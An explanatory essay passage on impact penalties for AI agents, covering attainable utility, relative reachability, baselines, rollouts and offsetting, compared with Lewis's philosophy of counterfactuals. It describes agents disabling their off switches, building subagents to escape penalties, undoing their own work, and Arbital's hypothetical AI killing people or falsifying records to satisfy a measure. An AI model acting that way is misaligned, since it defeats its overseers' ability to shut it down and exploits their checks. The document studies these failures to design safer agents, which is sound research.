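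The penalty is divided by a scaling term because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If we multiplied both auxiliary rewards by ten, the best way to maximise each would stay the same, but the unscaled penalty would rise to 110. The scaling term would also grow tenfold, to 180, so the scaled penalty would still be 0.61. The scaled penalty stays the same only when both rewards grow by the same factor. If we multiplied only the vase reward by ten, it would be 101/108, or 0.94, so the designer still decides how much each reward counts.

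The scaling term also gives λ a definite meaning in their experiments. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run. The agent could then collect nothing from any auxiliary reward, so the unscaled penalty equalled the scaling term, and reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task, whichever auxiliary rewards it had.

Turner and colleagues wanted to protect a goal that the designer had failed to write down. In their example, a factory robot that spills paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and one that breaks an expensive machine interferes with every goal that uses the machine. The designer's intended goal is probably among those affected. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals should therefore usually keep its ability to pursue the intended one, even if that goal isn't on the list.

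They tested this by making the auxiliary rewards random, assigning each state a number between 0 and 1. They used thirty rewards by default, but in the Box room five were enough to keep the box out of the corner. It is unlikely that one of five random rewards happened to favor keeping the box free. They take the result as evidence that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together.

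Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility in which each state has an auxiliary reward that gives 1 point for reaching it. Krakovna and colleagues' general form applies some function to the change in value from each source, then takes a weighted sum of the results. In the three-vase room, we could use three auxiliary rewards instead of eight, each of which gives 1 point if a particular vase is intact at the end. The average loss is then 1/3 for one broken vase, 2/3 for two and 1 for three, so each additional broken vase adds the same amount instead of less than the one before. However, we had to know that the vases were what mattered in order to choose those three rewards.

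### Should gains count too?

Relative reachability, as first defined, penalises the agent only when states become harder to reach. Turner and colleagues penalise any change in attainable utility, including increases. Penalising increases seems odd at first, because people don't usually mind if a robot becomes better at the right task.

The reason for penalizing increases in attainable utility as well as decreases is to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, someone will switch it off. An agent that is off can't collect any auxiliary reward, so its attainable utilities in the baseline are zero. If the agent disables the switch, they all go up. A one-sided penalty ignores these increases, but an absolute penalty counts them, so the agent incurs a large penalty for disabling the switch.

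Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a room where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reaches the goal. With the inaction baseline and discounting, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only decreases, and to leave it alone when they counted all changes. But an absolute penalty also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI running a chemical plant that finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. We would want it to do so, but an impact penalty discourages it.

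An agent can also get around the absolute penalty, because both measures cover only what the agent itself can reach or achieve. Naiff and Goel describe a result in which an agent builds a second agent that then acts independently. The new agent's abilities don't count as the first agent's, so the first agent can cause a large increase in power without a penalty. This doesn't work for decreases, because the first agent is still penalized for whatever it can no longer do. Counting increases is therefore a weaker protection than the off-switch experiment suggests.

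### Attainable utility in SafeLife

The early experiments used rooms with a few dozen states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, a game called SafeLife. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that attainable utility and similar measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli worked on this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

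SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It can also disturb a pattern just by walking up to it, because cells next to the agent can't come to life or die. The game has billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places in some tasks and for removing red cells in others. The reward doesn't depend on the green cells, which stand for everything else a person might care about.

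The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. It was used instead of a random reward for each state, which the agent could not realistically have learned to maximise across billions of states. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. The penalty was averaged over auxiliary rewards and had no scaling term. Its weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

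The researchers scored side effects with a different distance from the one in the penalty. They compared the arrangement of green cells at the end of a run with the arrangement the game would have produced without the agent. The score was the *Wasserstein distance* between the two, roughly the least movement needed to turn one into the other. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

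The table compares the agent that had the attainable-utility penalty with one that used the same learning algorithm and had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

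A simpler penalty, which roughly counted the cells that differed from the start, also did well on side effects in the three tasks without random cells. In two of them it did better than attainable utility. That isn't surprising, since green cells in those tasks changed only if the agent disturbed them, so the count was close to the side-effect score. But the agent consistently earned less reward with this penalty, partly because it was penalized for moving a crate that it could put back. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

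Turner and colleagues proved a bound that helps explain why attainable utility gives a smaller penalty in the crate example. Suppose the agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, and a reward function gives between 0 and 1 per step. Then the most reward the agent could collect from the two states differs by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.97, so for a change that takes five steps to reverse, the limit is about 4.7, out of a possible total of about 33.

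One auxiliary reward worked well, but four or eight worked worse, even though more had been better in the small rooms. The researchers suggest that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for most goals, so almost any single goal is enough to detect it, but they didn't expect extra goals to do harm. Most tests used the levels the agents had trained on. When every run took place on a new level, side effects increased, but the agent with the penalty still caused fewer than the agent without one.

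### Uses of the penalty in 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility as one part of a mathematical theory of *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. The agent has five goals, in order of importance: defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task.

The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so the penalty compares its beliefs before and after it acts. If u_1 to u_k are auxiliary functions that score states between 0 and 1, the penalty is

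(1/k) · the sum, over all i, of |expected u_i before − expected u_i after|.

One of these functions might be 1 when the off switch works and 0 when it doesn't. If an action lowers the probability that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6, that function contributes 0.3 to the sum.

The usual impact penalty has a single weight, so a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of impact. Nayebi instead uses five weights, with gaps between them so large that task reward can't outweigh the low-impact goal. In his single-step theorem, the best policy has a penalty of zero.

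Nayebi also changes the baseline, stipulating that the no-op leaves the world exactly as it is, so the agent compares its new beliefs with its present ones. In the belt room, this would amount to assuming that the belt stops during the no-op, so the vase's ordinary movement would count as the agent's impact. Turner's worry about shutdown also applies to this kind of baseline, but Nayebi's theory ranks deference above low impact, so the agent should accept shutdown anyway.

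The theorems assume that designers can supply reliable signals for all five goals. According to Nayebi, distances computed from a language model's internal representations work for conversations of about 4,000 *tokens*, the small pieces of text that such models process. He lists agents that use tools for hours at a time as an unsolved problem.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* carries the form of the attainable-utility penalty over to agents built on language models.

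Other recent work on such agents focuses on what an action changes, or whether anyone can undo it, rather than on how the agent's options have shifted. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out which actions an insurer should charge for. A contract lists the things outside the agent that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to other people. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for at least one of these, compared with a no-op, and the agent can't reverse the change by itself within set limits of time and cost. This definition still compares an intervention with a baseline, but the result is a yes or no instead of a distance.

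*POLAR* (2026) comes closer to unreachability. It scores each *tool call* (a single use of a piece of software) from 0 to 1 by how far the agent could undo it. If another call exactly reverses the first, the score is a weight the designer sets. If another call only makes up for part of the effect, the score is lower, such as 0.8 for a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2. A call that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0. The scores come from notes somebody has written about each tool, so the agent doesn't have to learn what it can reach.

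*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses an ordered scale to grade the harm that agents do. The grade depends on whether the environment offers a way to restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches other people, and whether the action gives someone new access. Like Lewis's similarity ordering, the scale ranks outcomes without measuring the distance between them, so it can be used to grade an agent after a test but not to calculate a penalty.

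A designer who knows what harm to expect can penalise it directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask each other for favours, some of which would harm a team that isn't present. Penalising the harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also made the agents less helpful, lowering the share of favours they granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

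Some systems use only verbal labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes the labels in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software tools. A tool's provider can mark it as read-only or destructive, for instance. These labels are advisory, and "destructive" doesn't distinguish between deleting one file and deleting a thousand.

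## Why would an agent undo its own work?

Even with an accurate do-nothing baseline and a sensible deviation measure, an agent can do its job and then undo the result. This is called offsetting, and Lindner and colleagues describe it as the agent covering up its tracks. It happens because completing the task also changes the world, and the penalty counts that change along with all the others.

### The vase goes back on the belt

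In the conveyor-belt room, which Krakovna and colleagues call Vase, the designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and leave it off. The agent receives its reward when it takes the vase off. In the do-nothing baseline the vase breaks, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for differing from the baseline as long as the vase stays whole.

Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 0.2 for each step away from the baseline, and ten steps remain. For simplicity, we count the room as back at the baseline once the vase is on the belt again.

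| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total | The vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off and leaves it there | 1 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | −1 | Whole |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back after one step | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Broken |

The agent does best by saving the vase for one step and then letting it break as it would have done anyway.

Changing the weight doesn't help, because no positive penalty makes keeping the vase safe the best option. At 0.05 per step, keeping the vase safe is worth 0.5, which is better than doing nothing, but putting it back is worth 0.95. Above 1 per step, the agent does nothing.

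Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns rewards for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. It might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway. They note that the inaction baseline penalises a single action many times over. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects this baseline partly because penalties can keep accumulating.

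Repeating the penalty can make keeping the vase safe worse than doing nothing, but the agent can have a reason to offset even without repetition. If the designer applied the 0.2 penalty just once, at the end of the run, keeping the vase safe would be worth 0.8 and putting it back would be worth 1, because the agent would avoid the penalty and still keep the reward.

### Which penalties led to offsetting?

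In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the reward for taking the vase off the belt was 50, and each run lasted 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so it nearly always left the vase safe. With the inaction baseline, most of the deviation measures made the agent put the vase back on the belt, causing the damage the penalty was supposed to prevent.

The starting-state baseline worked well here because the vase was whole at the start. But the same baseline made the agent take a person's sushi. In both rooms a belt carries something to its end, and the baseline favours stopping it. We approve of the result only in the vase room because we want the vase to survive and the person to eat.

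The table shows how the inaction baseline performed with each deviation measure in three of the four rooms. All the measures worked in the fourth room, Sushi.

| Deviation measure | Vase stays safe | Box stays out of the corner | Agent leaves the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | No | No | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, decreases only | No | Yes | No |
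| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, decreases only | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the measures succeeds in every room. If undiscounted relative reachability counts only decreases, the agent keeps the vase safe. It could still put the vase back at any time, so it has lost no options and has no penalty to remove. But the same measure lets the agent disable the off switch. Saving the vase and disabling the switch both leave the agent with more options than doing nothing would have, so a version that also counted increases would penalise it for both.

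Discounting restores the incentive to offset even when the penalty counts only decreases in reachability. If the agent did nothing, the vase would soon be broken. After saving the vase, the agent might need five steps to break it, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the broken-vase state falls from 1 to about 0.95 and the agent incurs a small penalty.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an online post about these experiments, attributes offsetting to the baseline but adds that the deviation measure can reduce offsetting by filtering the baseline's properties.

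### Rewarding the result

Lindner and colleagues attribute offsetting to what designers leave out of the reward. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. People want the task done because of its consequences, but nobody can assign a reward to all of them, so most get zero. The agent is still penalized for those consequences and gains nothing by preserving them.

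Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. In the example above, the agent would earn 1 point for each step the vase is off the belt. Keeping it off for all ten steps would then be worth 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8, while putting it back after one step would still be worth 0.8. They think it is reasonable to expect this of a designer, because keeping the vase safe is part of the agent's task, unlike the countless side effects it should avoid.

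Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects of the finished task.
- Some tasks have no finished state. The agent earns its reward bit by bit as it works.
- An agent that goes on earning points after the task is complete has a reason to avoid being shut down.

They regard offsetting as an unsolved problem, partly because people sometimes want an agent to undo what it has done.

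### Curing cancer and keeping the death rate constant

Arbital describes offsetting by a much more powerful AI, whose programmers ask it to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI predicts that a cure would reduce the number of deaths each year, so it cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep that number constant. Another AI, told to paint every car pink, might interfere with people's eyesight so that they don't notice.

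An agent can make the undoing part of the same step as the task. It could build a machine that takes the vase off the belt and puts it back at the press of one button, or develop a cancer cure that kills each patient on the day the cancer would have.

An exemption for everything that follows from completing the task would be too broad. If the AI used paint made of self-replicating machines, the exemption would also cover their replication. Arbital therefore considers a narrower exemption, for consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Almost any way of painting a car pink leads people to notice it, but very few release self-replicating machines. However, a typical result isn't always a good one. If we asked an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant, we would want it to err on the side of preventing a radiation leak, even if most ways of shutting the plant down released some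 radioactivity.

Programmers could also list the acceptable consequences of each task. For a cancer cure, these might include people feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources. Arbital suggests this might work if only a few consequences need listing, but the AI might then have a reason to influence what its programmers list.

### Worlds that return

Offsetting resembles a problem Lewis had to solve for counterfactuals, although neither he nor the impact-penalty papers make the comparison. In both, one history departs from another and later returns to it.

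- For Lewis, the reference is the actual history, in which Nixon never presses the button. The imagined history departs from it when he does. In w3 it returns approximately, because the signal fails but traces of the act remain. In w4 it returns exactly, because a huge miracle removes the traces as well.
- In the Vase room, the reference is the imagined history in which the agent does nothing. The actual history departs from it when the agent takes the vase off the belt, and returns when the agent puts the vase back and it breaks.

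Lewis can't let w3 or w4 be the closest world, because neither contains a war. He rules out w3 by giving approximate similarity little or no weight. A designer can't copy this solution, because an impact penalty measures approximate similarity to the baseline.

Lewis rules out w4 by ranking the avoidance of big miracles above exact match. If only exact match counted, a world that returned to our history would be closer than one that didn't, and the sooner it returned, the closer it would be. A penalty added up over time works like exact match with no rule against miracles. Each extra step at the baseline lowers the agent's total penalty by 0.2, and returning there adds no penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes this reduction.

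A penalty could also discourage the agent from putting the vase back by following Kment's rule, that a shared fact counts as a match only if it has the same explanation in both worlds. In the baseline the vase breaks because nobody moved it, but when the agent offsets its work, the vase breaks because the agent put it back. Under this rule the broken vase would not count as a match, so putting the vase back would be worth 1 − 2 = −1, the same as keeping it safe.

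The agent would no longer have a reason to put the vase back, but it wouldn't have a reason to leave it safe either, so at this weight it would do nothing. The rule would also give no credit for useful repairs. For example, if an agent spilled paint and mopped it up, the floor would be clean for a different reason than if it had never spilled any.

### What would a large miracle be for an agent?

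Lewis thought an exact return would take a large miracle because events leave so many traces. Rescuing a real vase might leave smudges on the glaze, a little heat in the air and a memory in anyone who was watching. A real robot can't perform miracles, so if the laws are deterministic in Lewis's sense, it could never return exactly to its baseline.

In a simulation, two different histories can reconverge on the same state without breaking any rule. Suppose the state of the Vase room consists of the agent's position, the vase's position and whether the vase is whole. If the agent puts the vase back, waits for it to break and returns to its starting square, the room is in exactly the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The simulation's rules determine the future from the current state, but not the past. The laws Lewis had in mind determine both, which is why reconvergence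 requires a miracle under them.

Outside a simulation, the agent needs to restore only the features that the penalty measures. This is one reason Armstrong and Levinstein propose a long and varied list of features. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. An AI would have to satisfy all the constraints at once, so they expect outsmarting the designers to become much harder as the list grows. This difficulty is the closest counterpart to Lewis's large miracle, because both depend on an event having many different effects that are hard to reverse together.

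However, a long list may be easier to satisfy than it looks. If the measured features include shards on the floor, a crash and a blocked drain, the agent can restore all three by putting one vase back on the belt. Putting the vase back can't remove traces of the agent's own activity, such as the electricity it used. But the list has to leave out anything that directly reveals whether the agent is on, so it omits some of the traces that would be hardest to erase.

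Unlike a miracle in Lewis's account, the AI may also search for an easy way to restore the features. Arbital warns that an imperfect measure gives an AI a reason to look for whatever the measure misses.

Armstrong and Levinstein's other proposal, which measures how hard it would be to detect the AI's influence fifty years later, accounts for traces directly. They concede that an ideal reasoner with access to all the facts might always be able to detect the AI, which fits Lewis's view that traces are hard to remove. But a penalty based on detectability could make offsetting more attractive, because a vase that survives for fifty years is better evidence of a rescue than one that broke a minute later.

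Elga's egg doesn't show that the kind of exact return an agent would need is easier than Lewis thought. In Elga's example, the world that comes to match ours has a different past, which has already produced the misleading traces. An agent has the same past as its baseline, so it would have to depart and then return, as w4 does. Just before w4 returns, Nixon's fingerprint and memory are still there, and the miracle has to remove them.

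He concludes that apparent traces of an event fall far short of guaranteeing that it happened, and that does carry over. The features a penalty measures are often only traces of what the designer cares about. Arbital's AI could keep the death statistics constant by falsifying the records instead of killing anyone. It might need only permission to edit a database, whereas false traces of the egg-cracking required extraordinary coordination among particles.

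The comparison with Lewis has limits, because he ranks worlds to find out whether a sentence is true, and his ranking does not affect which world is actual. If it made w3 the closest world, he would get the sentence about Nixon wrong and could revise the ranking. An agent uses its penalty to choose which world to bring about, so a mistake in the penalty may lead it to break the vase before the designer notices the mistake.

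An agent can also offset when it is right about what would have happened. The agent in the Vase room has selected the right baseline, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. It puts the vase back because the penalty is lower when the actual room is more like that baseline, and a better theory of which world is closest would not change that.

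## When should the imagined history branch off from the real one?

The agent in the Vase room puts the vase back because its penalty compares the room with an imagined history that split off before the rescue. The vase breaks in that history, so the agent keeps being penalized while the real vase is whole. If the imagined history split off after the rescue, it would also contain a whole vase, and breaking the real one would not reduce the penalty.

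### Branching at the last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one.

In the earlier example, the agent earned 1 point for taking the vase off the belt and lost 0.2 for each step the room differed from the baseline, with ten steps left. With the stepwise baseline, it loses 0.2 for taking the vase off, because doing nothing would have left the vase on the belt. After that, it loses nothing by standing still, because the baseline is also to do nothing. It would lose another 0.2 if it put the vase back.

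| What the agent does | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off and leaves it there | −1 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back after one step | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The agent now does best by saving the vase and leaving it alone.

Turner and colleagues also wanted a baseline that accounts for how people respond to the agent. Suppose an agent spills flour and someone starts to sweep it up. In a history where the agent has done nothing since the start, there is no spill and nobody sweeps. The stepwise baseline starts from the current state of the room, so it includes the sweeping, and the agent incurs a penalty if it interferes.

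### Effects that arrive later

The simplest stepwise baseline misses any delayed effect. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and the penalty counts only broken vases. Right after the action, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. Two steps later it falls and breaks, but by then the agent is standing still, so the vase is also broken in the baseline and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

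Krakovna and colleagues repair this with *inaction rollouts*. A rollout is the sequence of states that would follow if the agent took only no-ops from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. For each source of value x, such as the reachability of some state or an auxiliary reward, the rollout value of a state s is

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of γ^k · V_x(s_k),

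where s_k is the state after k no-ops from s, and V_x(s_k) is how much that state is worth according to x. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so this is an average over the future that gives later states less weight. The deviation between the actual state s and the baseline s′ is then

d(s; s′) = the sum, over all x, of w_x · f(RV_x(s′) − RV_x(s)),

where w_x is the weight of each source, and f either keeps only the losses or counts gains and losses alike.

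Suppose there is a single source of value, which is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, and γ is 0.9. If the agent leaves the vase on a shelf, the rollout value is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, the vase is whole now and one step from now, and broken after that, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent therefore gets a penalty of 0.81 when it puts the vase down. On a longer belt, where the vase would take 20 steps to fall, the penalty would be only 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so an agent that must break a vase can reduce its penalty by breaking it slowly.

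Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one later moment instead of averaging over every moment. This is easier to compute, but it misses anything that happens after that moment. To show why some rollout is necessary, they consider an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so acting now seems to change very little. With the discount factor in their experiments, 0.996, and an auxiliary reward of 1 point for each step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1 point if it is calculated without a rollout. It would be 250 points if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down. The version of their agent that could not compute rollouts, because it had no model of the environment, failed this test.

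### Twenty-four penalties in three rooms

Krakovna and colleagues compared the stepwise baseline with the starting-state and inaction baselines. They used *tabular Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates the table as it acts. The agent played each room 10,000 times. It tried random actions less and less often over the first 9,000 runs, then always took the action with the highest entry in the last 1,000. The researchers scored the final 100 runs.

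The agent had to learn which states it could reach. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and updated the shortest known paths after each move. The researchers gave it a perfect model of what a no-op would do, so the experiments test how an agent behaves with a correct baseline, but not how it would work one out.

The researchers combined the three baselines with eight deviation measures: two versions of unreachability, four of relative reachability and two of attainable utility. Each of the three rooms tested for one kind of bad behaviour. In Sushi the agent could interfere with someone's meal, and in Vase it could offset its own rescue. Box tested for *insensitivity to magnitude*, meaning a penalty that is no larger for severe damage than for slight damage. The table lists the faults that appeared.

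| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Insensitivity to magnitude | Insensitivity to magnitude, and offsetting if discounted | Insensitivity to magnitude |
| Relative reachability | Interference | Offsetting, unless undiscounted and counting only decreases | None |
| Attainable utility | Interference | Offsetting, though only some of the time when counting only decreases | None |

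With the stepwise baseline, agents using any of the eight measures left the sushi on the belt and did not put the rescued vase back on it. Unreachability still failed in the Box room, but every version of relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests.

With the inaction baseline, only the undiscounted version of relative reachability that counts just decreases did as well, but it let the agent disable its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues have no off-switch results of their own for the stepwise baseline, because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment and the off-switch environment is not deterministic.

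For each penalty, the researchers reported the weight that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who could write that measure down would hardly need an impact penalty. The results therefore show that a good weight exists for these rooms, but they give a designer little help in finding it.

None of the three rooms contains anything the agent should undo, so a baseline that removes every reason to undo things was bound to do well in them.

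### The open door

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to a baseline that branches at the start. They argued from a small example in which an agent has to go from a house to a store and must open the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Suppose a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and nothing else counts. When the agent opens the door, the rollout from the actual state ends with a broken vase, and the rollout from the baseline, in which the door stays shut, ends with an intact one. The agent immediately receives a stepwise penalty of 1, and closing the door later does not cancel it.

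Now the agent is outside, and a no-op would leave the door open. If the agent walks on to the store, the vase breaks in both rollouts, so the penalty is 0. If it closes the door, the vase survives in the actual rollout and breaks in the baseline. The penalty is then 0 if it counts only losses, and positive if it counts every change. Either way, the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason. The vase is whole in the history where the agent never left the house, so the agent can avoid the penalty for a broken vase by closing the door.

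In Vika's higher-stakes version, a car accelerates towards its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead, and will then keep moving at the same speed unless it brakes. Rollouts predict the collision, so the penalty for accelerating already includes it. One step later the collision is what would happen by default, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking would probably count as an impact. Stuart Armstrong commented that this makes the stepwise penalty inconsistent over time, because hitting the pedestrian counts as an effect of the agent before the car accelerates but not a moment afterwards.

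The penalty could be changed so that gains cancel losses. Closing the door would then restore the point the agent lost by opening it, but the agent would also get credit for any other gain over doing nothing. In the sushi restaurant, taking the dish away preserves options that the person would have removed by eating it, so the agent would get credit for interfering. It could also get credit for disabling its off switch.

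### A car with nobody steering

Late branching causes a different problem when doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway. At every moment, the stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent stopped driving right then, which is probably a crash. Branching at the start isn't always safe either, since the agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving.

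A baseline that contains a crash hides smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that spills coffee in a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The crash would have spilled the coffee anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty. Rollouts don't help, because they too consist of no-ops after the agent's one action, so the car crashes whether or not the agent spilled the coffee.

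Lindner and colleagues object to these rollouts more generally. An agent that jumps can't land properly in a rollout, because it isn't allowed to act after the jump. They suggest letting it continue with its current policy instead, which would let it land properly. On the highway, however, this would mean comparing an ordinary journey with a crash. If the penalty counted gains as well as losses, staying on the road would then incur a large penalty. The designer would also have to change the baseline, for example to a policy that follows the road.

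### Which effects should an agent undo?

Closing the door is offsetting, just as putting the vase back on the belt is. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two by how the effect relates to the task. The open door was only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it. The unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the task, so the agent should leave it alone. The stepwise baseline removes the motive for both kinds of offsetting, while the inaction baseline can create a motive for either.

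Vika prefers to branch at the start and prevent the unwanted kind of offsetting by rewarding states in which the task is complete, which gives the agent a reason to keep the vase off the belt. In the door case, the reward for being at the store doesn't depend on the door, so the agent still has a reason to close it.

The three objections by Lindner and colleagues to rewarding completed states still apply. The store example illustrates the one about side effects. If the agent stops in the entrance and blocks it, a reward large enough to keep the agent from going home again may also keep it in the doorway.

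For designers who can't write such a reward, Vika suggests a hybrid. The baseline branches off at the start, and the branching point moves to the current moment each time the agent receives a reward. Once the agent has earned its reward for the vase, the imagined history begins with the vase off the belt, so the agent has nothing to offset. The agent going to the store earns nothing until it arrives, so its baseline still has the door closed while it stands outside the house. The designer also has to run rollouts each time the branching point moves, or the agent could set up a delayed harm just before collecting its reward.

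The hybrid requires rewards to be rare and to come only when the agent has achieved something. If the agent received a small reward at every step, its branching point would move at every step, and the hybrid would become the stepwise baseline again, including its problem with the open door.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model, a graph of what depends on what, to tell the two kinds of offsetting apart. The designer finds the state that completes the task and forbids the agent to interfere with that state's effects. The vase is whole because it is off the belt, so the agent may not touch it, but the agent may close the open door because it comes before the goal. They leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem. The rule also protects harmful effects. If the rescued vase ended up blocking a fire exit, that would be an effect of completing the task, and the agent would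 have to leave the exit blocked.

### Pollock's coat

Philosophers also disagree about when an imagined history should branch off. Lewis's second priority is to maximize the region of exact match, and a world that branches off later matches ours for longer. In *The coat problem*, Gallina and Spolaore use the name *late departure* for this idea that two worlds are more similar the more of their past they share. The *late-divergence objection* is that late departure gives absurd results when the antecedent doesn't specify when something happened.

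The standard example comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who imagined leaving his coat somewhere it could have been stolen on two occasions. In Gallina and Spolaore's version, the coat belongs to John, who left it in a restaurant. A thief could have taken it at 1:00 or at 1:30, with equal chances, and would have sold it to a pawnbroker called Fence if the theft had happened at 1:30. Nobody took it. Worlds with the 1:30 theft branch off later, so they count as closer. This implies that if the coat had been stolen, it would now be in Fence's shop, which we have no reason to believe.

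Hájek gives a stranger example. He and billions of other people did not click their fingers at any time last year. On Lewis's priorities, if he had clicked his at some time during the year, he would have done so at the last possible moment, midnight on New Year's Eve. If all the others had clicked theirs too, they would have done so at the same instant. And if the year doesn't include its final midnight, it has no last moment, so for any world where he clicks, there is a closer one where he clicks later.

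His next example is an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, that didn't decay last year. Decay happens by chance, and the atom was slightly less likely to decay in each second of the year than in the one before. Yet Lewis's priorities imply that if it had decayed last year, it would have done so in the final second, the least likely one. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so the last second is only about 5 per cent less likely than the first. But the year has more than 31 million seconds, so any claim about which one it would have been is almost certain to be wrong.

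Hájek points out that Lewis made a weaker claim in the same article, that "a lot of" exact match is worth a small miracle. This suggests looking for enough match rather than as much as possible.

Bennett gave another answer in 2003, that the imagined history should branch off before the start of the period the antecedent describes. In the coat example, it would branch off before the first opportunity for theft, so that both thefts remain possible. Schwarz used to accept this answer, but *A fork time puzzle* describes two problems he now sees with it.

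One problem with Bennett's branching point is that it breaks an inference that seems beyond doubt. Suppose John would have bought a new coat if a thief had taken his old one at 1:00, and also if a thief had taken it at 1:30. Then surely he would have bought a new coat if the old one had been stolen. But Bennett's branching point for "if it had been stolen" is earlier than the one for "if it had been stolen at 1:30". The two antecedents therefore lead to different worlds with a 1:30 theft, and nothing guarantees that John buys a coat in both.

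The other problem is that early branching brings back backtracking. Schwarz returns to proud Jim and furious Jack, who quarrelled yesterday, and considers the claim that Jack would have helped if Jim had asked him either yesterday morning or today. This sounds false, because Jack would have refused today. But if the imagined history branches off yesterday morning, before the quarrel, then the easiest way for Jim to ask today is for the quarrel never to happen. Jack then helps him whenever he asks, so the claim comes out true. Schwarz ends the discussion without a solution.

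Gallina and Spolaore still favor late departure, but they measure it by how long a world has been separate from ours when the antecedent comes true. If each theft needs 15 minutes of preparation, the 1:00 world branches off at 12:45 and the 1:30 world at 1:15. Both have then been separate for 15 minutes, so they are equally close, and it is false that the coat would be in Fence's shop. The same method seems to work for the finger-click, which takes no more preparation in March than in December. But it depends on the preparation times being equal. If the 1:00 thief had needed 20 minutes, the 1:30 theft would be closer again, even if the two thefts were equally likely.

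### What a stipulated branching time settles

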